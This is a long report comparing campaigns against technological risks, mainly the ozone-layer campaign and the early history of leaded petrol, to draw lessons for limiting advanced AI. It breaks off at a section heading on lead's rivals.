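# Why some campaigns about technological risk produced effective action and others stalled, and what this means for advanced AI

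## How campaigns about technological risk can be compared

A risk campaign is an organised effort by scientists, citizens, officials or firms to have a technology limited because of a danger they see in it. Industrial countries have had many such campaigns over the past century, against targets as different as petrol additives and hydrogen bombs. Some led to rules that removed most of the harm. Others took decades to make progress, or led to speeches and treaties that changed little.

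People now campaign for limits on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. Both the campaigners and their sceptics appeal to history. Sceptics cite the mixed record of arms-control agreements between rival states. Matthijs Maas responds in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) with a long list of technologies that governments and firms delayed or dropped, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Because the record is so mixed, either side can find examples to support its view. To compare campaigns fairly, researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as success and which circumstances to look for in every case.

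### The ladder of effective action

The results of a campaign can be placed on a ladder with five rungs:

1. Attention: the public and officials discuss the danger.
2. Promise: a government or firm commits itself to do something about it.
3. Rule: a law, treaty or binding standard comes into force.
4. Changed behaviour: people make, sell or use less of the dangerous thing.
5. Reduced harm: fewer people get hurt, or the danger shrinks.

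Suppose that painters begin to lose the feeling in their hands, and their union traces the trouble to a solvent in a cheap varnish. Newspapers report the story, the health minister promises to act, and parliament bans the solvent. The union has now climbed three rungs. But the ministry has four inspectors and no quick test for the solvent, so workshops keep buying the old varnish from abroad and sales barely fall. If the ministry then acquires a test, sales may collapse, but the manufacturers may switch to a related solvent that does the same damage. The union would then have reached the fourth rung, because sales of the old varnish fell, but not the fifth, because painters would still be losing the feeling in their hands.

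In all the cases, effective action means a rule, treaty or practice that measurably changed what people made or used, so it starts on the fourth rung. The definition includes practices because a campaign can skip the third rung. Researchers sometimes keep a de facto moratorium, a halt that no law requires. Reduced harm would be a better standard if one could always measure it, but nobody can count the nuclear wars that a treaty prevented. A campaign has stalled if, in the period examined, it did not get its main demand, or got it without any change in behaviour.

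### The collective action problem

Restraint can fail even when everyone would gain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a collective action problem as a situation in which every member of a group does better if all take some step than if none do, but their conflicting interests threaten to leave them all worse off.

Take ten countries, each of which can ban a polluting product. A ban costs the country that imposes it 3 units, in lost sales and dearer goods. It also brings 1 unit of benefit to each of the ten countries, including the one that acts, because the pollution crosses borders. One country's result then depends on its own choice and on the number of others that ban the product:

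| | Nine others ban | Four others ban | No other bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| This country bans | 7 | 2 | −2 |
| This country refuses | 9 | 4 | 0 |

A country gets 2 units more by refusing in every column. All ten countries can work this out, so they all refuse and get 0, although each would have got 7 if none had refused. Game theorists call this structure a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats climate change among nations as a free rider problem, a collective action problem in which each party has an incentive to leave the effort to others.

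In the same example, two things can remove or weaken the dilemma. If a new product cuts the cost of a ban from 3 units to half a unit, a country that acts alone comes out half a unit ahead, so it no longer faces a dilemma. A smaller group can also benefit from acting without the rest, a possibility that an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes in general terms. If four countries ban the product, each gains 1 unit even if the other six do nothing. Any one of the four could leave and get 3 units from the remaining bans, but the other three would then only break even. If they gave up as well, the country that left would get nothing, so it has a reason to stay. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century when he argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that his own failure would end the project, whereas a thousand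 people would each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

### Who pays and who gains

Within a single country, a campaign's success depends heavily on how the restriction it seeks would distribute costs and benefits. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits do. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains the reasoning, and Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives the usual name for each type and an American example.

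| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Telecommunications |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing tax loopholes |
| Many | A few | Client politics | Spending on rivers and harbours |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Increases in welfare |

Limits on a dangerous technology usually belong in the second row, because a handful of firms stand to lose a great deal while millions of people each gain a little safety that they may never notice. Such limits can still pass, and Wilson's example was the car safety legislation that the United States passed in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised businesses. A legislator can gain a good deal of publicity by attacking an evil, especially one linked to a named company or an identifiable victim. But this makes compromise hard, since a softened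 bill loses the moral appeal that won it support.

Wilson also distinguished new policies from amendments to existing ones. Organised groups can seldom win a wholly new kind of regulation without the help of dramatic events, unusual leadership, a new political elite or the gradual build-up of ideas in the media. Once the first law exists, the dispute over whether government should act at all tends to fade, and later changes follow a different pattern.

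Gustavsson found a weakness in the scheme, because costs depend on the baseline chosen. A cut in Sweden's top tax rate is a benefit to a few people when compared with the existing rate, but a smaller burden on them when compared with no income tax at all. Technology policy has the same ambiguity. A ban costs a chemical company a lot compared with unrestricted sale, but perhaps very little compared with the harsher ban it expects next year. A firm's interest can therefore change with its expectations, even if the proposal stays the same.

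### The dilemma of knowledge and control

Neither the payoff table nor Wilson's accounts for time. The British historian of science David Collingridge addressed it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time the harms are clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and those with a stake in it resist change. Regulation before use (ex ante regulation) sets rules before a technology exists or is widely used, when it is easy to control but its harms are poorly understood.

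The legal scholar Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that experience refutes the literal form of the dilemma, which would mean that nobody ever controls a technology in time. He then asks where the dilemma is most severe. A technology's novelty is a poor guide, because a new engine may do its damage through exhaust gases that chemists understand perfectly well, and regulators can then use familiar tools. The worst accidents involving nuclear reactors and airliners are harder to understand because they are rare and have tangled causes, but strong control makes up for weak knowledge. Competent organisations run a limited number of facilities, and the possible disasters are so dreaded that hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle. Hazardous research is the extreme case, since experts may be unable to estimate the risk at all, yet public funders can suspend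 funding while they investigate.

Parson's first hard case is a newly discovered way that a widely used product causes harm, such as the smog that chemists traced to car exhaust in the 1950s. Scientists have honest doubts about the new claim, and advocates with money at stake add more. The other hard cases are risks that depend mainly on how people choose to use a technology, and loosely bounded fields that share a single name, among which Parson counts genetically modified organisms and AI. A rule based on such a name can easily miss the danger. Researchers got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning, for example, by making small advances in technique.

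Time can also help a campaign. Parson observes that advocates of control often lose the first round or two and win later, because the harm grows with the industry and becomes harder to dismiss, while engineers show that cleaner methods are affordable. Governments made manufacturers clean up their cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Parson adds that this pattern holds only if the environment can withstand the delay. If the damage is sudden or irreversible, a campaign that loses the first round may have no later chance to prevent it.

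### Eight conditions and four choices

These ideas suggest eight conditions to look for in each case. They are circumstances that a campaign mostly finds rather than makes.

The first is concreteness, the extent to which a harm has identifiable victims, a short causal chain and something that people can see or measure. A short causal chain leaves opponents fewer links to dispute, and a measurable harm gives regulators a quantity to limit. The popular argument for concreteness is weaker. Psychologists long held that one identified victim moves people more than a statistic does, but FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, records that Maier and colleagues found no support for the effect in 2024 when they repeated a classic study from 2007.

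A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a danger. The political scientist Thomas Birkland limited the term to events whose harm falls on a particular place or community and which officials and the public learn of at the same time. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, drop both requirements so as to include financial crises, pandemics and corporate scandals. Their wider definition suits technological risk better, since specialists often know of a danger before anyone else. To test how such an event affects opinion, they had people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States read press coverage of the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused Facebook data. In all four countries, the coverage raised support for regulating technology companies and made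 the issue matter more to readers, and anger accounted for part of the shift. This is good evidence that coverage of a focusing event can change opinion, but it doesn't show how often public anger leads to a law.

Expert agreement is the extent to which qualified people without a stake in the outcome accept that the danger is real and agree on its cause. Disagreement usually favours one side. Parson cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that when nobody is sure how many fish can safely be caught, political pressure pushes the estimate upwards.

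Three conditions concern the producers:

- A substitute is another product or method that gives users most of the benefit without the danger, at a bearable cost.
- Industry alignment is a state in which powerful producers gain from a restriction, or lose less by it than by resisting.
- Few producers means that a small number of firms, laboratories or states make the thing, so that an agreement needs few signatures and each party can see what its own defection would do.

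The remaining two matter most between states. Verifiability is how well outsiders can check that a restriction is being kept. Without it, a government that honours a treaty cannot tell whether it is the only one doing so, which is its worst outcome in the payoff table. A low national cost of acting first means that one country can restrict the technology alone without losing much in trade or security. In the table, this is the case where a country loses less by imposing a ban than the 1 unit it gains from that ban.

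The eight conditions are not independent. A good substitute reduces what a country loses by acting first, and it may also win the industry's support, especially if the firms that sell the old product also sell the new one. Counting how many conditions a case meets therefore gives only a rough idea of its chances of success.

These circumstances are separate from a campaign's choices, which include its demand, message, allies and tactics. The painters' union cannot decide whether a harmless solvent exists, but it can decide whether to ask for a ban on the current solvent, a ban on all varnish, or masks for its members, and it can ask the varnish makers' competitors for help. The distinction is not strict, because a union with money could pay chemists to look for a better solvent, and choosing a different demand can make compliance much easier to verify. Separating choices from circumstances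 still helps avoid the common mistake of crediting a campaign's skill with a victory that favourable circumstances made easy, or blaming its tactics for a defeat that no tactics could have avoided.

### The seven cases and the limits of the method

The comparison covers seven cases:

- CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which destroy the ozone layer
- lead in petrol
- climate change
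- nuclear weapons, with the campaigns for a ban on tests and for a freeze on arsenals
- research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms) and on mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules)
- genetically modified crops in Europe
- landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision

The outcomes of the seven cases range from the removal of most of the harm to very little change. Historians and officials have documented the cases well enough to show who did what and when. Three of the cases each include campaigns about related technologies, so some of the background conditions are similar.

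This report deliberately compares campaigns that succeeded with campaigns that stalled. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows why both are needed. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that all of them kept trade unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression and growth. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and the relationship was slightly negative, because slow-growing countries repressed their unions just as often. Studying only successful campaigns could lead to the same mistake, since the failed ones may have had the same advantages.

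Even with failures included, seven cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one of the eight conditions, which allow 256 combinations even if each is a simple yes-or-no question. The cases are also famous, and dramatic events help make a campaign famous, so the set probably contains more focusing events than a fair sample would. It also cannot show how many campaigns faded despite a disaster. Maas describes another bias, in which people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop but mostly forget the technologies that nobody built. Few now recall, for example, that the United States abandoned Project Westford, a scheme to secure radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. Famous cases may therefore make restraint look rarer than it has been.

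Hindsight also distorts comparisons between campaigns. Anyone who knows that an industry conceded will be inclined to find that its interests favoured conceding, so the evidence for each condition has to date from before the decision. Even with such evidence, the campaign may not have caused the outcome. Kolb points out in *Protest and Opportunity* that parties, interest groups, the media and public opinion all influence a policy at the same time as a protest movement, and that theories for separating their effects remain underdeveloped.

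A campaign's success also does not prove that the danger was real, because a ban prevents the experience that might have shown whether the campaigners were right. A similar doubt can remain when a technology goes ahead safely. Before new particle colliders opened at Brookhaven and CERN, a few experts thought that the collisions might conceivably set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Assessments reassured most of the specialists, the experiments went ahead, and no disaster followed. Parson allows that the decision to proceed may have been either sound judgement or a lucky gamble.

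## CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases made of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. General Motors' laboratories developed them in the 1920s as coolants for refrigerators. Because they neither burn nor poison people, manufacturers later used them in spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these gases. Countries have since phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

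Diplomats attributed the success of the campaign against CFCs to a new environmental conscience, while the chemical companies said they had simply followed the science (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). A third explanation, popular since, is that the problem was easy because substitutes already existed.

### From a theory to an aerosol ban

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of CFCs in the air and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still there. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California at Irvine, asked what would become of them. Their 1974 paper in *Nature* proposed a chain of events:

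1. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground and rain does not wash them out, so over the years air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, where the ozone layer lies.
2. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split a CFC molecule, which releases a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃). This leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO).
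4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms join as O₂, and the chlorine is free to attack another ozone molecule.

A chlorine atom reacts with ozone to form chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), which then reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). Because the chlorine is not used up, a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. This was still theory, as nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

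The chemical company DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon, and in the mid-1970s it owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it asked Congress to wait two or three years, funded research with other producers, and warned that industries dependent on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people.

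In 1975, before the federal ban, Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. This threatened up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business. Oregon banned CFC aerosols and New York required labels on them. In 1978 federal agencies banned nearly all the remaining aerosol uses. By then the ban cost spray makers little, because other propellants worked well enough.

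The American ban on CFCs in sprays cost the country's CFC producers a good deal. Their factories now had too much capacity, and the price of CFCs stayed flat in real terms for over a decade. European governments refused to copy the ban, so European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, and the American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. For the next ten years, DuPont wanted to avoid another rule that applied only to American companies.

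The campaign then lost momentum. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending controls to other uses of CFCs, citing a National Academy of Sciences forecast that the chemicals would destroy 16 per cent of the ozone. DuPont helped found a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, but Maxwell and Briscoe judge that the industry hardly needed one. The public thought the aerosol ban had solved the problem. The Academy lowered its forecast to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1982 and 1983, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes.

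### The ozone hole and DuPont's first change of position

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which created a forum for negotiation but set no limits on any chemical. Two months later scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. The models had predicted only a slow thinning over many decades.

Researchers argued for two years over whether chlorine or some natural process was causing the ozone loss over Antarctica. The American weather and ocean agency NOAA (2026) gives the current scientific explanation. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps very cold air over Antarctica, where thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Chlorine and bromine from man-made gases interact with the cloud particles, which lets them destroy ozone rapidly.

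Campaigners used the ozone hole to argue for action long before anyone had explained it. In 1986 David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council called for immediate cuts to avoid an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". The EPA's new head, Lee Thomas, said that society could no longer afford to experiment with the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe see the hole as a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one, because a "hole" alarmed people in a way that a falling trend line had not.

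At DuPont, the physicist Joe Steed and the atmospheric scientist Mac McFarland began their own review in June 1986. They knew from industry data that sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales, and that CFC use would keep growing by several per cent a year. Almost every model run using those figures predicted a significant loss of ozone. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the director of the Alliance both concluded that strict American regulation was coming unless the industry acted first. In September 1986, just after a similar announcement by the Alliance, DuPont announced its support for an international limit on CFC production.

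DuPont had little to lose by this. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, by the political scientist Falkner, notes that CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of the company's revenue in 1987. Their profit margins were also below average. DuPont stood to gain from substitutes, which it expected to sell for five to ten times the price of the common CFCs. They required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few rivals could make them. Refrigerator makers could absorb the higher price because coolant is a tiny part of a refrigerator's cost. But no customer would pay it while cheap CFCs were still on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments, and only an international rule would also bind DuPont's European competitors.

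Falkner gives less weight to the prospect of profit. In Falkner's account, the treaty was a second-best outcome for companies that had fought regulation for over ten years, and they lost a profitable niche. Gustavsson's baseline problem applies here too, since the treaty was a loss compared with unrestricted sales but a gain compared with the harsh, US-only law that DuPont's managers expected in 1986. Some of the profit companies had hoped for never came, because Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted several substitutes.

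### Montreal and the decision to leave CFCs

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze production of the main CFCs, then cut it by half over about ten years. It also froze production of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. DuPont supported the protocol without much enthusiasm. Its officials had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years rather than the ten the EPA proposed, and they still maintained that the science justified a limit on growth but no immediate reduction.

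The evidence grew stronger almost at once. Research aircraft flying into the hole detected chlorine monoxide, the compound in steps 3 and 4 of Molina and Rowland's cycle. On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed advised the head of the Freon division to cut production, and later that month DuPont announced that it would leave the CFC business altogether, with a target date of 2000.

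DuPont's managers said they had acted on the science alone, and one told Congress that nobody had mentioned money that week. Money may not have come up, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the managers had no need to discuss it because the company had already moved towards substitutes in 1986. A manager at ICI, DuPont's British rival, was not surprised by the decision because it had been clear for some time that CFCs would be phased out. Falkner adds that the panel's findings did not dictate any particular policy. Most companies that used CFCs read the same findings and kept defending the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise. DuPont's head of external affairs also warned colleagues that another producer would take the credit if they hesitated.

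The science explains the timing of DuPont's 1988 decision better than the decision itself. DuPont dropped its research in the early 1980s, when forecasts of ozone loss became milder. When the forecasts worsened in 1988, it already had a commercial plan that fitted them.

### Whether the substitutes came first

DuPont's research spending is a good test of whether substitutes made the treaty possible. The company spent about $70 million on alternatives in the second half of the 1970s, under the threat of regulation. It had identified several candidates by the end of the decade, but all were too toxic or too expensive. It withdrew the funding when the threat receded in the early 1980s and resumed it when the threat returned in 1986. Spending then rose to more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope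 to compete because they were more expensive".

Chemists knew of possible substitutes before Montreal, but no company was selling them on the scale required. The main replacement for refrigerators and car air conditioners was HFC-134a, one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. In 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production before 1993. DuPont finished its first large plant in September 1990, three years after governments agreed to the cuts.

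Aerosols are even clearer evidence that having a substitute is not enough. American companies had shown by the late 1970s that sprays work without CFCs, yet most European firms kept using CFCs for another ten years. Within two years of the Montreal Protocol, the European aerosol industry as a whole was switching to hydrocarbons, flammable gases such as butane, which proved cheaper than the chemical industry's own replacement.

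Falkner nonetheless argues that government rules alone don't explain how technology changed. The treaty placed the same limits on every use of the main CFCs, but the industries using them responded at very different speeds. In 1987 electronics manufacturers called the solvent CFC-113 essential, the chemical companies thought it the hardest CFC to replace, and the American military required its use. In 1988 AT&T and a small company, Petroferm, announced that a naturally derived product could clean circuit boards, and other firms redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigeration companies, which had close ties to the CFC producers, waited for them to supply a replacement, and their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. The delay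 left 140 million American cars still with CFC air conditioning when DuPont planned to end production in 1994, and the US government asked the company to continue for another year.

The evidence fits a middle position. The threat of regulation made companies look seriously for substitutes, and the early research gave negotiators in 1987 reason to believe the industry when it said it needed about five years. How quickly each use of CFCs ended after that depended on the firms.

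### How the treaty works

The Montreal Protocol bars members from importing CFCs from non-members. Bans on exporting CFCs to non-members, and on importing goods containing CFCs from them, followed in stages. *The Green Spiral* (Kelsey, 2014) argues that such measures help because countries want to avoid exclusion from trade and worry less that others will free-ride.

In the earlier payoff table, each of the ten countries always did 2 units better by refusing a ban. Trade restrictions can change that. Suppose every country with a ban also stops trading in the product with those that refuse, and each lost trading partner leaves a refusing country half a unit worse off. If nine others ban, the tenth gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 by refusing and 7 by joining. If only two others ban, it gets 2 − 1 = 1 by refusing and 0 by joining, so it stays out. Joining becomes the better choice once more than four others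 have joined. Such a trade measure therefore needs a large group at the start, and the Montreal Protocol could come into force only when at least eleven parties, with two-thirds of world consumption between them, had ratified it.

Trade measures only partly explain the Montreal Protocol's success. Climate negotiators also discussed them but never adopted them, and Kelsey concludes from this that governments agree to such penalties only when they already have the will to act. The United States had strong reasons of its own to act on ozone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, comparing Montreal with the Kyoto climate treaty, argued that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so.

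Poorer countries had weaker reasons to give up CFCs. Industrial countries consumed more than 80 per cent of them, but consumption elsewhere was growing fast enough to cancel out the treaty's cuts. Poorer countries already had later deadlines, and at a meeting in London in 1990 the richer countries created the Multilateral Fund to help them pay for conversion. The richer countries also promised to ease access to the new technology but refused to make companies license it, which protected DuPont and its competitors. The fund still operates, and in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. Expert estimates of the need had started at $1.2 billion, according to a draft meeting report from the Ozone Secretariat.

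The treaty also provides for its own revision. Panels of scientists and engineers, some of them from industry, report at least every four years. The parties can then speed up the cuts for a listed chemical by a decision that binds everyone without a new round of ratification. Only the addition of a new chemical requires a formal amendment. For industrial countries the main steps were these:

| Meeting | CFCs | Other chemicals |
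|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze, then a cut of half over about ten years | Freeze on halons from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | Methyl chloroform, a solvent, added |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End of halons by 1994; end date of 2030 for HCFCs |
| Vienna, 1995 | No change | HCFCs end in 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment |
| Kigali, 2016 | No change | Gradual cuts in HFCs |

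Companies used HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone, as a stopgap. HFCs do not damage ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### The green spiral

Each round went further than the last, and Kelsey attributes this to a "green spiral" in which a modest first rule leads some companies to invest in alternatives. A company that has built a factory for a substitute will lose its money unless governments restrict the old product, so it lobbies for restrictions, or at least stops lobbying against them. Politicians can then pass a stricter rule, which brings more investment.

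The sequence of events in the ozone case fits well. Between the Montreal and London agreements, DuPont started building two commercial plants and by one account spent nearly $250 million on developing substitutes. ICI built an HFC-134a plant for about £30 million. But producers moved at different speeds, which allows a better test because every government had the same science.

| Country and main producer | Investment in chlorine-free substitutes, 1987–1990 | Government's position by the London meeting |
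|---|---|---|
| United States, DuPont | Aggressive | For ending CFCs by 2000 |
| Britain, ICI | Aggressive | Moved from opposing regulation to supporting it |
| France, Atochem | Weak | Still relatively resistant |
| Japan, several firms | Weak | For ending CFCs by 2000 |
| Germany, Hoechst | Weak | For an earlier end than 2000 |

Britain and France are the best evidence for the spiral. Both had opposed strong controls in 1987, and only the country whose main producer invested heavily changed sides. Kelsey acknowledges that Germany does not fit. Its government turned against CFCs in 1986 because green politics was strong there, before its industry had any new interest to defend. The American case fits only loosely. DuPont had the largest programme of all, yet doubted that CFCs could be phased out completely by 1997, the date the European Community wanted. Given five countries and this many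 exceptions, the spiral is a plausible contributor but probably not the whole cause.

DuPont changed its position a year before the Montreal Protocol, so the expectation of a rule had already produced some of the effect that Kelsey attributes to the rule itself.

Investment can also hold policy back. If a first rule rewards a partial solution, companies that invest in it may oppose stricter rules later. DuPont and Atochem had invested in HCFCs, and at Copenhagen they and the air-conditioning manufacturers helped win a late phase-out date of 2030. ICI had mostly skipped HCFCs in favour of HFCs, and Falkner links this to Europe's push for faster limits on HCFCs.

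### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds. Its bromine destroys ozone much as chlorine does. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992, and in 1997 they agreed that industrial countries would stop using it by 2005. They allowed exemptions for "critical uses", where a user had no technically and economically feasible alternative and going without would seriously disrupt the market. For 2005 the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The exemptions shrank in most years after that, but Californian strawberry growers still had one in 2016. The phase-out still does not cover fumigation of traded goods against pests.

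Methyl bromide came under the same treaty and scientific panels as CFCs, but it also has large natural sources, which gave its defenders an extra argument, and its commercial position was very different. A refrigerator maker could pay several times more for coolant and barely notice, whereas a strawberry grower without a good fumigant risked losing part of the crop, and competitors in Mexico had until 2015 to stop using methyl bromide. No company had a profitable replacement to sell, either. The most direct one, methyl iodide, went on sale in the United States in 2007, but its manufacturer withdrew it in 2012 after protests over its toxicity. Much of the evidence on whether alternatives were feasible therefore came from growers who would bear the cost of switching, whereas the companies that advised governments on CFCs included some that hoped to sell the alternatives.

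Kelsey's theory predicts weaker rules for chemicals that enter the negotiations late, before any rule has changed the interests of the firms involved. Methyl bromide fits this prediction, but it may also be that growers had too little to gain for any early rule to lead them to support stricter ones. The campaign eventually ended most uses, roughly a decade after the agreed date.

### The ozone layer today

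The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to the 2022 edition, as cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 everywhere else if current policies continue. The amount of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

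The ozone hole's size varies too much from year to year for a single year to show the trend. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a maximum ozone loss of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because the polar vortex was unusually strong. A NASA-affiliated scientist quoted by NOAA estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

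Since 1987, the treaty has exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals, from its limits. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape, but Reimann, Western and colleagues find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that industrial emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, these emissions could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The parties discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but postponed a decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

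## Leaded petrol

In December 1921, Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors' laboratories in Dayton, Ohio, discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, would stop a gallon of petrol from knocking. Knock occurs when some of the fuel in a cylinder explodes before the flame from the spark reaches it. It wastes power, and it kept engineers from building engines with higher compression, which get more work out of the same fuel. Tetraethyl lead spread around the world, as did CFCs, which the same laboratories developed later.

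Doctors and chemists warned of the danger before leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Even so, about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead from 1930 to 1976, according to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005). The companies that sold lead always argued that engines needed it and that nobody had shown it harmed the public. The lead content of American petrol fell by more than 98 per cent between 1970 and 1986.

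### The deaths of 1924 and the decision to resume sales

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The director of the service's pharmacology division opposed an investigation, which might take a year, and preferred to rely on the manufacturers for data. Midgley told the Surgeon General, the head of the service, that the company had no experimental results but expected the average street to be free of detectable lead.

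The first official study was hardly independent. Rosner and Markowitz describe in *A 'Gift of God'?* how General Motors paid the Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, to expose animals to exhaust. By 1924 the contract required the bureau to submit its papers to the Ethyl Corporation for "comment, criticism, and approval". General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had just set up Ethyl to sell the additive.

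In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died. Another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Reporters then uncovered earlier deaths at Dayton and at a DuPont plant. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) gives a total of 13 to 15 deaths for the three sites, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines quickly published a reassuring report on tests of exhaust on animals, but critics pointed out that it had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

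The deaths put tetraethyl lead on the front pages, but the victims had handled it in concentrated form, so the companies could promise safer factories and leave the petrol as it was. The Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's authority on industrial poisons, said there that a company might control conditions in a factory, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save oil. Most of the health officials present thought a ban unfair without proof of harm, and the Surgeon General had no legal power to impose one.

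Ethyl suspended sales that month while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee compared 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with 57 who did not, and with 61 men from two factories known for lead dust. It found some damage to red blood cells but no outward signs of poisoning. To estimate the lead in street air, it relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban.

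The committee knew its evidence was weak, because the drivers had used leaded petrol for only about two years and few cars were burning it yet. It warned that longer and wider use might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research. Sales resumed in June 1926, and Congress never funded the research.

### The rivals to lead

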